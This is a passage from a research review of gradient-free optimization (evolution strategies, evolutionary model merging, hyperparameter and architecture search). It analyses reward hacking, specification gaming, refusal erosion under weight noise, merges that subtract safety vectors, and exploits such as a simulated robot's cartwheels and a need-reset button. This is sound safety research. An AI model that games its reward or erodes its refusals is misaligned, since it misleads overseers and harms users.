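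Training with ES lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, ES raised accuracy by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. ES also changed the model's outputs more on tasks it was not being trained on. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by a KL divergence of 0.62 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. After training on the first task alone, ES had changed the outputs on that task slightly less than GRPO had. Qiu and colleagues found much the same, but Hoy and colleagues conclude that ES does not always have this advantage.

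In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues disputed the link between distance and forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models. But when they undid up to about 90% of the changes, starting with the smallest, accuracy on the trained task remained broadly stable, so most of the movement had contributed little to what the model had learned.

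They also trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on five other kinds of task, including science questions and programming. The table averages their results over those five. The "any of 32" columns count a question as solved if at least one of 32 sampled answers is right.

| Model | One answer: before | ES | GRPO | Any of 32: before | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
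| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 35.1% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 37.3% | 38.8% | 39.6% | 74.7% | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 78.4% |

Neither ES nor GRPO did serious damage. ES outperforms GRPO only when the model gets many attempts, because GRPO makes the model's answers more alike. The greater variety of answers under ES could be a drawback for a safety score, since even one harmful answer in 32 may be unacceptable.

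Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. They may be right, but their experiments don't isolate this cause. The experiments included the 1.5-billion-weight model that Abdi and colleagues had used, but changed the training task, the amount of data and the test of other abilities all at once.

One finding by Hoy and colleagues supports distance as the explanation. When they moved the original model's weights in a random direction, its performance on unrelated tests declined in much the same way as when they moved them in the direction ES had taken. They also found that 300 rounds per task harmed performance on earlier tasks far more than 100 did, but this fits both explanations, because extra rounds increase the distance the weights move as well as the opportunity to overfit.

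An experiment could separate the effect of the training data from that of random drift by changing only the number of training examples, which leaves the drift the same. Another could change only the number of copies, which alters the drift but not the data. Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest reading is that ES can cause forgetting but doesn't always, and that continuing to train after the score levels off is a bad idea.

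### Random noise and refusals

These three studies measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not whether the models still refused harmful requests. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on this in *Aligned but Fragile*. They added random noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and measured how often it complied with requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. Two of the three automated judges that scored the answers were language models trained to recognize harmful content, and the third only checked whether an answer began with a standard refusal phrase.

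| Noise added | HarmBench's own judge | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal-phrase check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights, weakest level | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weights, strongest level | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Internal activations, strongest level | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Noise in the weights weakened refusals according to all three judges, but they differed on how much. The model's average accuracy on 11 ordinary tests also fell from 67.8% to 59.9% under the strongest weight noise, so some of the apparent harm may be garbled text that no longer begins with a refusal. The judges differed most on the last row, where the model was most damaged, so a search that produces many damaged candidates could get very different results depending on the judge.

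Unlike pure noise, ES moves the weights away from changes that lower its score. But if the score covers only mathematics, the update does nothing to preserve refusals, and random drift could weaken them even without specification gaming. This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues added noise in a single step and did not run ES on an unrelated task.

They did test whether zeroth-order optimization, a close relative of ES, could make refusals more robust. Their version adds random noise to one copy of the model, subtracts the same noise from another, and moves toward the copy with the lower error. On its own, this was too slow and unstable for safety training, so they first ran 100 steps of ordinary gradient training on safety data, then a few zeroth-order steps on the layers where disturbing the weights weakened safety most.

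The gains were small and uneven. The clearest appeared when the model's weights and activations were rounded to four bits, a drastic way to save memory. The rate of harmful compliance, as measured by Llama Guard, was then 25.0% after gradient training alone and 17.7% with the extra steps. Under strong weight noise, the rate was about one percentage point lower with the extra steps according to two judges and about one point higher according to the refusal-phrase check, a difference of only a handful of prompts either way.

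When Liu and colleagues applied the extra steps without choosing particular layers, all three rates under strong weight noise stayed exactly the same. This is surprising because the method scores noisy copies of the weights, so it should help most against weight noise. There may have been too few steps, but the result gives little support to the idea that scoring noisy copies reliably produces sturdier behaviour. The experiment also doesn't test gaming, because it trained on examples and used no safety score that the model could exploit.

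### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared full-weight ES with gradient training on a learned reward model or safety score with a known flaw. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and reward hacking often exploits its mistakes. A direct test would plant a flaw in such a scorer, give both methods the same number of scored answers, and use many random seeds and an independent judge. It should include some exploits that still work when noise is added to the weights, because the smoothing hypothesis predicts no advantage for ES on those.

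Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest substitute in *ESSA*, though their method doesn't evolve all the weights. It first trains a small set of add-on matrices with gradients, then uses CMA-ES to adjust a few thousand numbers that control their strength. In one experiment, they trained Mistral-7B, a language model, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model as the evaluator.

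ESSA earned a higher reward than GRPO. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to new prompts, it preferred each model's answers 12% of the time and called the other 76% ties. ESSA's extra reward therefore brought no visible improvement. ESSA may have gamed the specification by exploiting errors in the reward model, or GPT-4o may have missed a small but real difference. Either way, the result gives no evidence that evolution is less prone than GRPO to exploiting a flawed reward model.

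In a second experiment, with a different reward model, answers grew 19% longer with ESSA and 15% longer with GRPO. This may be a sign of specification gaming, because reward models often overvalue length, though longer answers can also be better. ESSA's answers grew more even though it had moved the add-on weights only a little over half as far from their starting point as GRPO had. This fits Wahi's argument that distance alone can't rank methods by how easily they exploit a score.

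Korotyshova and colleagues also warn that ESSA can need many more scored answers than GRPO. In a test of instruction following, ESSA used about 1.76 million scored answers and GRPO used 123,000. Each scored answer is another chance to find a mistake in the evaluator, so a fair comparison of gaming has to report the number of scored answers along with the final reward.

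## Experiments with evolutionary model merging

Evolutionary merging takes less compute than any other gradient-free search on a large language model, because it reuses finished models and adjusts only a few numbers. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* applies optimized merging to models with about 100 billion weights. Most evolutionary merging experiments select for skills such as mathematics, though a few select for safety.

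### A Japanese mathematics model

Akiba and colleagues started from three models with seven billion weights each: Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which are good at mathematics in English. All three descend from Mistral-7B, which served as the base model for the merge.

Before adding the task vectors, their merging method randomly sets a share $p$ of each vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to compensate. Where the models' changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only the changes whose sign has more total support. The search tunes six numbers, two for each source model: how much of the task vector to add and what share of its entries to keep.

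CMA-ES started with every number at 0.5 and tried nine recipes per generation, so its 1,000 trials took about 111 generations. Each recipe's fitness was its accuracy on 1,069 school mathematics problems in Japanese. The team selected the recipe with the highest fitness and tested it on 250 different problems from MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark.

All these problems came from the GSM8K test set. Akiba and colleagues didn't use the training set, the natural source of fitness questions, because open mathematics models had already trained on it and early trials found that it couldn't be used to measure accuracy properly. A search scored on those questions might have favoured recipes that preserved memorized answers.

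The second method kept the weights fixed and searched for a path through the layers of two models. The search started from a list of all 64 layers in order, repeated three times, and selected which of the 192 positions to include. It also tuned a 64-by-64 table of scaling factors for the jumps between layers. This search scored 12,800 candidates on batches of 200 questions. The team held back 200 of the 1,069 questions and kept the version that did best on them. A third model combined both methods by stacking layers from the merged model and Shisa Gamma.

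The table shows each model's accuracy on MGSM under two procedures. The first is the team's own, which gave no worked examples and required the models to reason in Japanese. The second comes from a standard Japanese test suite that prompts the models differently. The last column shows the average over the suite's nine tasks, including MGSM.

| Model | MGSM, team's procedure | MGSM, standard suite | Nine-task average |
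|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 29.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 38.8 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| Weight merge | 52.0 | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer merge | 36.4 | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Both methods | 55.2 | 40.0 | 66.2 |

The weight merge beats every source model under both procedures, although its lead over the best of them shrinks from 22 points to 11. A second search, which replaced WizardMath with a model under a more permissive licence, reached 52.4 under the team's procedure, so the first result was probably not luck.

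The layer search looks less reliable. Adding it to the weight merge raised accuracy by 3.2 points (eight of the 250 test questions) under the team's procedure, but lowered it by 10 points under the standard suite. The fitness score used one style of prompt, so the search did not penalize models that did worse with another. The search may have overfit to the evaluator in a way that new questions alone would not reveal, because the test questions were already new to it. The drop could also be damage that any rearrangement of layers tends to cause.

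A smaller problem is that luck may have raised the layer merge's score of 36.4. The order of the two models matters, and the team tried all six ordered pairs of the three source models and reported the best scores. If the team chose among the pairs by test score, and all six were equally good with independent errors, luck would add about 4 points to the winner's score. Sakana AI (2024), the company where the team works, describes a stricter procedure in its announcement, in which the winner of the search is run on the test set only once.

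Akiba and colleagues also used gradients to train each source model on the same 1,069 questions, once by updating all its weights and once by training small add-on matrices. The best result on MGSM was 43.2, and five of the six trained models got worse on the nine-task average. Merging had an advantage in this comparison because a merge can draw on three models' skills, while each training run started from one. Still, the comparison complicates the earlier finding that evolution strategies damage unrelated abilities more than reinforcement learning does. The merging search adjusts only six numbers, so it can produce only mixtures of working models, whereas an evolution strategy lets billions of weights drift.

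### What a short recipe protects against

A merge recipe with a few dozen numbers has limited room to fit the quirks of its test questions. The earlier guarantee for a fixed list of candidates can put a figure on this. Suppose that rounding each number in a recipe to one of 100 values makes no real difference to the merged model. With six numbers there are then $K = 100^6$, or a trillion, possible recipes. However the search adapts, it has to end at one of them. With $n$ questions and 95% confidence, every recipe's score is within

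$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(40K)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For 1,069 questions this is 12 percentage points. For a recipe with 64 numbers it is 37 points, and for seven billion separately adjusted weights it is far more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, but they show why fewer numbers are safer.

Akiba and colleagues gave different groups of layers their own settings and saw no notable improvement, which they attribute to the small data set. They also added irrelevant models, such as a German one and a biomedical one, to the set being merged. Accuracy on MGSM was 50.0 with no irrelevant models, 48.4 with four and 40.8 with eight. Extra models give the search more ways to overfit, but they also make good merges harder to find in 1,000 trials, and the test scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

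Merging models with only a few coefficients does not protect against a score that omits an important behaviour, because a single coefficient scales everything that a source model's extra training changed. Suppose a mathematics model also lost most of its refusals during training, and each increase of 0.1 in its coefficient adds two points of mathematics and removes five points of refusals. A search that scores only mathematics will raise the coefficient. The gain in mathematics is real and carries over to new questions, so the search will appear successful on a holdout of mathematics problems, and the loss of refusals will go undetected.

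Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that their merged models inherit the source models' limitations and sometimes give incoherent answers. They also note that their study did not cover alignment, so we can't tell from their scores whether the winning recipe made the model more or less willing to help with harmful requests.

The coefficient can also be negative. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that subtracting the task vector of safety training can turn a safe model back into an unaligned one. The survey treats this as a risk of deliberate misuse, but a search could do the same without anyone intending it if safety training lowered the score on the target task by a few points. The documentation for Arcee AI's *mergekit-evolve*, a widely used tool inspired by the Sakana work, recommends allowing negative weights for merging methods based on task vectors.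 This is sensible for finding better merges, but it also allows the search to find this exploit.

The tool runs CMA-ES on whatever tasks the user lists, with a default limit of 100 merges that it may exceed by half. Its documentation warns only in passing about the choice of tasks. It tells users that they may pick built-in benchmark tasks, adding "don't be naughty", or write their own, and it later recommends writing their own. The company's tutorial, *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit*, makes the same point jokingly. Its writer claims not to be "an evil little gnome" and so defines custom tasks instead of optimizing directly on the scores of a public leaderboard.

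These warnings protect the leaderboard more than the user. Optimizing on custom tasks keeps the public benchmarks usable for testing, but a search can overfit or game a custom task just as easily. The tool saves the recipe with the best fitness so far, and it is up to the user to test that recipe on anything else.

### Estimating fitness from a few questions

Marking more than a thousand answers for each of 1,000 merges takes a lot of computation. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate that the full search by Akiba and colleagues would take over a month on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Their method reduces the computation about fiftyfold by testing each merge on a small random sample of questions and predicting its answers to the rest.

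The predictions use item response theory, which examiners developed for scoring tests such as the SAT. It gives each model a list of abilities $\gamma$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$ and a list $\alpha_i$ of the abilities it calls for. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_i \cdot \gamma - \beta_i)}}.$$

Mencattini and colleagues estimate the questions' properties from public results of many other models. They run each source model on the full question set once to find its abilities. They then assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its source models' abilities, so that the sample only has to reveal the weights in that sum. If the sample is a share $\tau$ of the full set, the estimated accuracy is

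$$\tau \times (\text{accuracy on the sample}) + (1-\tau) \times (\text{average } P_i \text{ on the other questions}).$$

With 20 questions out of 1,000, the predictions supply 98% of the score. The 20 real answers matter mostly through their effect on those predictions, so a few lucky ones can raise the estimate for hundreds of questions that the merge never saw. (A second version of the estimator puts more weight on the sample.)

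One kind of error a search can exploit is noise from the small sample. The prediction step reduces this noise compared with counting correct answers, and the estimator was more accurate than earlier ones when Mencattini and colleagues tested it on six merged models.

The other is a failure of the assumption about abilities. Models sometimes interfere with each other when merged, and the result is worse than either source. Mencattini and colleagues concede this but argue that it matters little, since they care only about merges that improve on their sources. But the search identifies those merges by their estimated scores. If interference ruins skills that the 20 questions barely test, the estimator, which can't model interference, will overrate the merge, and the search will be more likely to select it. The estimator's accuracy on six merges is weak evidence of its accuracy on the search's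 winner, which is selected for having the highest estimate among hundreds of candidates.

The theoretical guarantees in *MERGE³* are also weaker than they appear. The first assumes that the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. From this, *MERGE³* concludes that the selected recipe's true performance is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, but the correct bound is $2\varepsilon$. For example, an estimator that is never off by more than 5 points could score a recipe with a true accuracy of 70% at 65%, and one with a true accuracy of 61% at 66%. The search would then choose the second recipe, whose true accuracy is 9 points lower.

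The second guarantee uses the average error instead of the largest. If the average is taken separately for each candidate, the guarantee fails because of the winner's curse. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good merges with independent errors, the average error was about 2.5 points, but the best score was about 10 points too high. Correlation between merges makes this gap smaller, but the guarantee still fails.

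The method still found good merges. A merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models beat each of the four by 4 to 19 points on a reasoning test in that model's language. On Japanese mathematics, the method's merge was clearly better than its source models but less accurate than the one from the full search. To check that the gains did not come from exploiting a small data set, Mencattini and colleagues merged the Italian model with itself and found no improvement. This check is weak because merging a model with itself gives the search very little to vary. Merging it with an irrelevant model would have been more informative.

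A small sample would be riskier for a safety score. If a merge gives harmful help on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 20 will include none of those prompts 82% of the time. The estimator would then have to predict the failure from public results of ordinary models, which may never have failed in that way.

### Competition for points

In an ordinary evolutionary search, descendants of one successful candidate can take over the population, along with any exploit it carries. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, a merging algorithm that makes this less likely. M2N2 keeps an archive of models, repeatedly merges two of them at a random split point in the weights, and adds the result if it scores higher than the worst model in the archive.

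Each question has a fixed number of points, and the models in the archive share them. For questions marked right or wrong, a model's fitness is

$$\sum_j \frac{s_j}{z_j},$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly and $z_j$ is the number of models in the archive that do. With 15 models, a question that everyone solves is worth 1/15 of a point to each, and a question that only one model solves is worth a full point to that model. M2N2 also chooses the second parent for its strength on questions where the first one fails.

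Abrantes and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a model trained to shop on simulated websites. They gave each algorithm 1,000 evaluations and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Model or search | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping model | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES, 32 coefficients | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
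| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The genetic algorithm's archive converged on nearly identical models, while M2N2's stayed varied for longer. Abrantes and colleagues attribute the poor result for CMA-ES to its fixed division of the weights into layers. CMA-ES might also have overfitted, since it had 32 coefficients and the fitness score included only 100 shopping tasks. The mathematics half of the fitness score came from GSM8K's training questions, which Akiba and colleagues had rejected because mathematics models had already seen them. The final scores are not inflated, because they used separate test questions, but the fitness score may have misdirected the search.

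Sharing points should slow the spread of an exploit, because its value falls as more models acquire it, but it should also make a new exploit more rewarding. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question. Models that answer correctly get no credit, so the first model to give the key's mistaken answer collects a full point, 15 times as much as for a question everyone solves. The same applies to a prompt on which a safety judge makes a mistake. Abrantes and colleagues did not test either effect. Diversity might still help a person inspecting the archive, who could compare a suspicious model with models without the exploit.

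Their image-generation experiment is a rare case where the final test used a different measure from the search. M2N2 selected merges by how closely each generated image resembled the real photograph for its caption. Abrantes and colleagues then measured the distance between the overall statistics of the generated and real images, where lower is better. M2N2's merge scored 13.21, slightly better than the 13.51 of a CMA-ES merge whose search had minimized that distance. M2N2's merge also handled English prompts well, although its search had used only Japanese ones, so an ability that the score does not measure can survive a merge search. However, several source models already had this ability, and an unsafe behavior shared by several source models would persist in the same way.

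### Merging with and without a safety objective

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024), an early study of safety in model merging, tested several popular methods that ignore safety. The merged models inherited their sources' misalignment along with their expertise, and a single unsafe source model could make the merged model unsafe. The researchers then generated synthetic data on safety and on the subjects of interest, and added both to the objective of merging methods that tune their coefficients on data. This treated safety as another skill to maximize, and the resulting models did well on both safety and expertise.

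Merging can also make a model less safe when none of the source models is deliberately unsafe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes instruction-trained models back toward their base models in about nine steps, for one Gemma model and one Qwen model. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell toward the base models' level of about 43 to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed; for Qwen they stayed between 60 and 62%. A search that used only the hazardous-knowledge test to score mixtures would not have steered away from the less safe ones.

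That paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as its base model, which is already public. The two sweeps are consistent with this, but it isn't guaranteed. A network's behaviour doesn't change linearly with its weights, so a merge could combine the base model's lack of refusals with the instruction-trained model's skill at following instructions.

Some later methods restore safety with very little search. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues) interpolates between the weight changes from specialist training and those from alignment training, which produces specialist models that are safer and still useful. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues) merges a model's weights from before and after specialist training, which needs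 no extra safety data. Because these methods try few mixtures, they are less likely to select one that exploits flaws in a safety test, so their results on that test are easier to believe.

Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *The Forgotten Shield*, put a safety score directly into an evolutionary search. They worked on medical models that read both text and images, which had lost some of their refusals during medical training. To get a safety vector, they deliberately made the original base model unsafe, for example by training it in reverse on a little harmful data, and subtracted the result from the base. They removed the part of this vector that pointed in the same direction as the medical task vector. CMA-ES then chose separate safety and medical coefficients for every layer, which makes 56 numbers for a model with 28 layers. The fitness was

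$$\lambda_1 \times (\text{medical accuracy}) + \lambda_2 \times (\text{safety rate}),$$

with both measured on validation data and the safety rate covering general and medical requests.

Zhao and colleagues report much better safety with little loss of medical skill. They describe the search as maximizing medical performance subject to safety constraints, but its objective is a weighted sum, which contains no constraint. If the two weights are equal, a merge that loses five points of safety and gains six points of medical accuracy will score higher. Removing the overlap between the two vectors doesn't prevent this, because vectors at right angles in weight space can still affect the same answers.

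Another option is not to choose the scores' weights in advance. A multi-objective search returns the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one score without losing on another, and a person then picks from it. Minut and colleagues support this in Mergenetic. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) applies it to instruction following, mathematics and programming, then rescores the recipes on the front with held-out data. This second measurement would be valuable for a safety score, because a lucky score on one objective is enough to put a recipe on the front, so the front tends to collect overrated candidates. Held-out questions correct the lucky scores, but they won't expose a loophole if the same judge marks them.

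A kind of test that the search never used would give better evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues report that, before any merging, the medical model Lingshu-7B scored 0.475 on HarmBench's harmful requests presented as text. The score fell to 0.2375 when an attack called FigStep put the requests into images. A search scored only on text could raise the text score and leave the image score unchanged. An informative experiment would select merging recipes using only text prompts, test the best ones on image attacks with a different judge, and compare them with a simple mixture not optimized for safety.

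## Experiments with hyperparameter and architecture search

A merging search scores combinations of existing models, but a hyperparameter or architecture search usually has to train a new model for each candidate. Because training takes a lot of compute, researchers often reduce the work of evaluation by using small validation sets or few random seeds, or by estimating how good a network would be without training it fully. Each of these shortcuts makes the score less accurate. For hyperparameter search, several teams have published complete records of thousands of tuning runs, which other researchers can use to count how often selection on the score did harm.

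### How often tuning overfits

Schneider and colleagues define overtuning by comparing the current winner with earlier winners. They reanalysed seven such collections of search runs, in which the search tried settings at random or from a fixed grid and kept whichever had the best validation score. The collections also record each model's performance on separate test data that the search never used.

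To compare runs on different tasks, the researchers divided the loss from overtuning by the most that the run could have gained:

$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{E_{\text{final}} - E_{\text{best}}}{E_{\text{first}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{first}}$ is the test error of the first setting tried, $E_{\text{final}}$ is that of the final winner, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest test error of any winner along the way. Suppose the first setting has an error of 20%, a later winner reaches 15%, and the final winner has 16%. Relative overtuning is then 0.2, because the search lost a fifth of its possible gain. A value above 1 means that the final winner has a higher test error than the first setting.

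About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had an overtuning value below 0.1. In about 10%, the value was above 1, meaning that tuning left the model worse than the first setting did. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no winner improved on the first setting by more than 0.001, because the formula would divide by almost zero. Runs with a value above 1 make up about 6% of all runs, but the true share of runs harmed by tuning could be higher, since replacing the first setting could also have made the model worse in the excluded runs.

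One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs and was severe in over 15%. To find out why the collections differed, Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 random search runs of 500 settings each, all from one collection. The table converts their results into multipliers. The last two rows come from a smaller comparison with 250 settings per run.

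| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of overtuning when it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| 25 validation splits instead of one | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| A flexible learner (CatBoost) instead of a simple linear one | × 5.0 | × 15 |
| Scoring by log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| A Bayesian optimizer (HEBO) instead of random search | × 1.09 | × 0.74 |
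| Another Bayesian optimizer (SMAC3) instead of random search | × 1.21 | × 0.77 |

More data and more validation splits helped, as one would expect if noise is the cause. Log loss reflects how confident the model was in each answer, whereas accuracy only counts right and wrong answers. A refusal rate also counts yes-or-no outcomes, so it may be as easy to overtune as accuracy, though nobody has tested this.

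In theory, a search could overfit faster when past scores guide its next choice. In practice, Bayesian optimizers, which search this way, overtuned slightly more often than random search but less severely, and the settings HEBO chose were slightly closer to the best setting tried. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the optimizer's internal model of the scores may smooth out some of the noise. They also cite a comparison on 64 data sets in which Bayesian optimization produced slightly better models than random search but a larger gap between validation and test scores.

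Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off after about 380 of the 500 settings. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) warns that overtuning may become visible only after many settings have been tried, so a short search may not reveal it, and describes overtuning as an open problem. One proposed remedy is to draw a new validation split for every setting. In Schneider and colleagues' data, this cut the odds of overtuning by about a quarter in the case where earlier work had found it useful, but slightly raised them overall.

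Most of this evidence comes from small models trained on tabular data. The flaw in the score is noise, which an ordinary holdout set will reveal.

### Cartwheels in a physics simulator

Hyperparameter tuning can also exploit a flaw that persists when the random seed changes. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned PETS, a program that learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. One task was HalfCheetah, in which the program controls a simulated robot and earns reward for forward speed.

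The experiments compared several tuning methods, including random search and population-based training, an evolutionary method that changes settings while the models are still training. At regular intervals, population-based training replaces the worst fifth of the models with copies of the best fifth, then multiplies the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.2. The copies include the network weights, so the method selects on weights as well as settings.

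Some of the tuned robots did continuous cartwheels instead of running, which let them go much faster. Some became so fast that the simulator, MuJoCo, failed with a numerical overflow error. The best tuned settings scored about ten times as high as those chosen by a human expert.

The cartwheels and the overflow are separate problems. The designers had assumed the robot would run, but the reward measured only its speed, so cartwheeling could earn reward too. Zhang and colleagues describe the overflow as a bug that lets forward speed rise to infinity. They don't report how much of the tenfold gain depends on the bug, or what share of tuned robots learned to cartwheel.

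When the team retrained PETS with the best settings on five seeds, some of the runs hit the bug again, so a check on fresh seeds would have confirmed the high scores. The clues to the bug were the simulator's error messages and a robot visibly rolling across the screen.

PETS discovered the cartwheel during its own training, and the tuning search then favoured settings that led to it. One variant of population-based training returned a model to an earlier checkpoint whenever performance dropped sharply. When the team tuned the planner with this variant, the robots learned to run fast but never to cartwheel. A robot has to stumble and fall before it can learn to roll, and the variant kept returning the model to a checkpoint from before the falls. Rejecting every temporary loss can thus prevent a search from finding an exploit, but it would also rule out good solutions that start badly.

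The team presented the broken simulator mainly as a sign of how much tuning can achieve. In a later article, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) drew a second lesson from it, that researchers had for years used MuJoCo scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left progress in the field open to gaming.

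### A preregistered search over rewards

Most reports of gaming come from researchers who noticed something odd after the fact. Metoyer (2026) published the protocol for *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, including the statistical tests, before running the search. Metoyer used the search to design an extra reward to help a reinforcement-learning program explore small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes.

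The reward works like a set of four needs, which the program satisfies by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing something. Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Three numbers per need set its weight $w_k$, how much one event relieves it and how fast it grows back, so the search had 12 numbers to adjust. At each step, the program receives the fall in its total drive,

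$$V = \sum_k w_k h_k^2.$$

Metoyer tested 120 rewards with CMA-ES and 120 with random search. For each reward, Metoyer trained the program on two tasks with three seeds per task. The reward's fitness was the program's average success rate over all of training. Metoyer then trained the program again with the three best rewards from each method, using ten new seeds per task. Both rounds together took 1,560 training runs.

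| Finalist | Fitness in the search | Fitness on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower in the second round and all three random-search finalists scored higher, which reversed the order of the two groups. The drops look like the winner's curse, since three seeds per task give a noisy score. But that can't explain why the random-search finalists improved, and Metoyer points out that the two groups had different seeds in the second round, so one group may have had easier seeds. Two of the CMA-ES finalists also came from the same generation and therefore shared their original seeds, so they are not independent examples of a lucky score.

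The final tests, which used 20 new seeds per task, were more favorable to CMA-ES. Its winning reward did about as well as random search's on the two original tasks. On a third task that the search had never used, it reached an average success rate of 0.457, compared with 0.298 for random search's winner. The CMA-ES search score was inflated, but the search had still found a useful reward. One winner from each method is too few to determine which method is better in general.

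Metoyer then took the CMA-ES winner and retrained the program on one of the original tasks with a new action available. The action set every need to zero without a penalty, and the program received the resulting fall in drive as reward. The four weights add up to about 2.56, and every need starts at 0.5, so a reset at the first step gives a reward of $0.25 \times 2.56$, or 0.64, which is the most possible in an episode. Before the test, Metoyer predicted from this number that learning would collapse.

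With the reset, the average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of seeds that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to four. In a separate set of runs with no extra reward, the program averaged 0.286, which is higher than its average with the searched reward and the reset.

Judging by the reward's parameters, this may be because three of its four needs never grow back. After one reset, picking up a key or opening a door earns nothing more for the rest of the episode, so the program loses the guidance the reward was supposed to give. Late in training, the program pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than if it had picked among its seven actions at random, and its behaviour was still fairly random overall.

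In this experiment, the program that exploited the reset learned by gradients, using a reward that the gradient-free search had chosen. The search could not select against rewards that were exploitable through a reset, because no candidate had a reset available. Metoyer tested only the CMA-ES winner with a reset available, so it's unknown whether random search's winner would have been less exploitable.

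### Cheap estimates of a network's quality

Compute is a bigger problem in architecture search. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that the first methods trained every candidate fully and needed thousands of GPU-days. Faster evaluation methods cut this by a factor of ten to a thousand, but their scores reflect a network's true performance less accurately.

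Training each candidate briefly and keeping those that do best saves time, but it favours networks that learn quickly at first, which may not be the ones that end up best. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect for training settings in their robot experiments. In four of eight comparisons, the ranking after the shortest training was negatively correlated with the ranking after full training. Each comparison covered only six settings, so the individual correlations are unreliable, but a dependable shortcut would not have produced so many negative ones.

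Another method trains a single large network containing all the candidate architectures, then scores each candidate with the weights it inherits. These shared weights are a compromise between many designs, so a candidate may score well because they happen to suit it, and its rank can change once it has its own weights. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this ranking bias among the known weaknesses of such methods.

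The scores that take the least compute require no training. Computing one involves passing some data through a network with random starting weights and measuring a property that tends to accompany high accuracy after training, such as how differently the network responds to different inputs. *FENAS* (2026) notes that each of these scores usually reflects only one local property, so its reliability depends on the data set and the designs being compared.

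Many of the scores used to rank candidate networks without training them mostly measure size. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Synflow, a popular score, is essentially a smooth count of a network's weights. Bigger networks are often more accurate, so such a score can appear to work well when the candidates differ in size. It does much worse when they differ mainly in how their parts are connected. A search that relies on it will tend to choose the largest network allowed, whether or not the extra size helps.

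Yang and colleagues conclude that no single training-free score reliably beats a plain count of weights or operations across both kinds of test. Their method combines five scores, briefly trains about 6% of the candidates, and uses the results to correct the ranking of the rest. On four collections of image networks, its rank correlation with true accuracy was between 0.715 and 0.946, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The strongest earlier combinations scored between 0.55 and 0.61 on their worst collection. The method did poorly on a collection of language networks with a very different structure.

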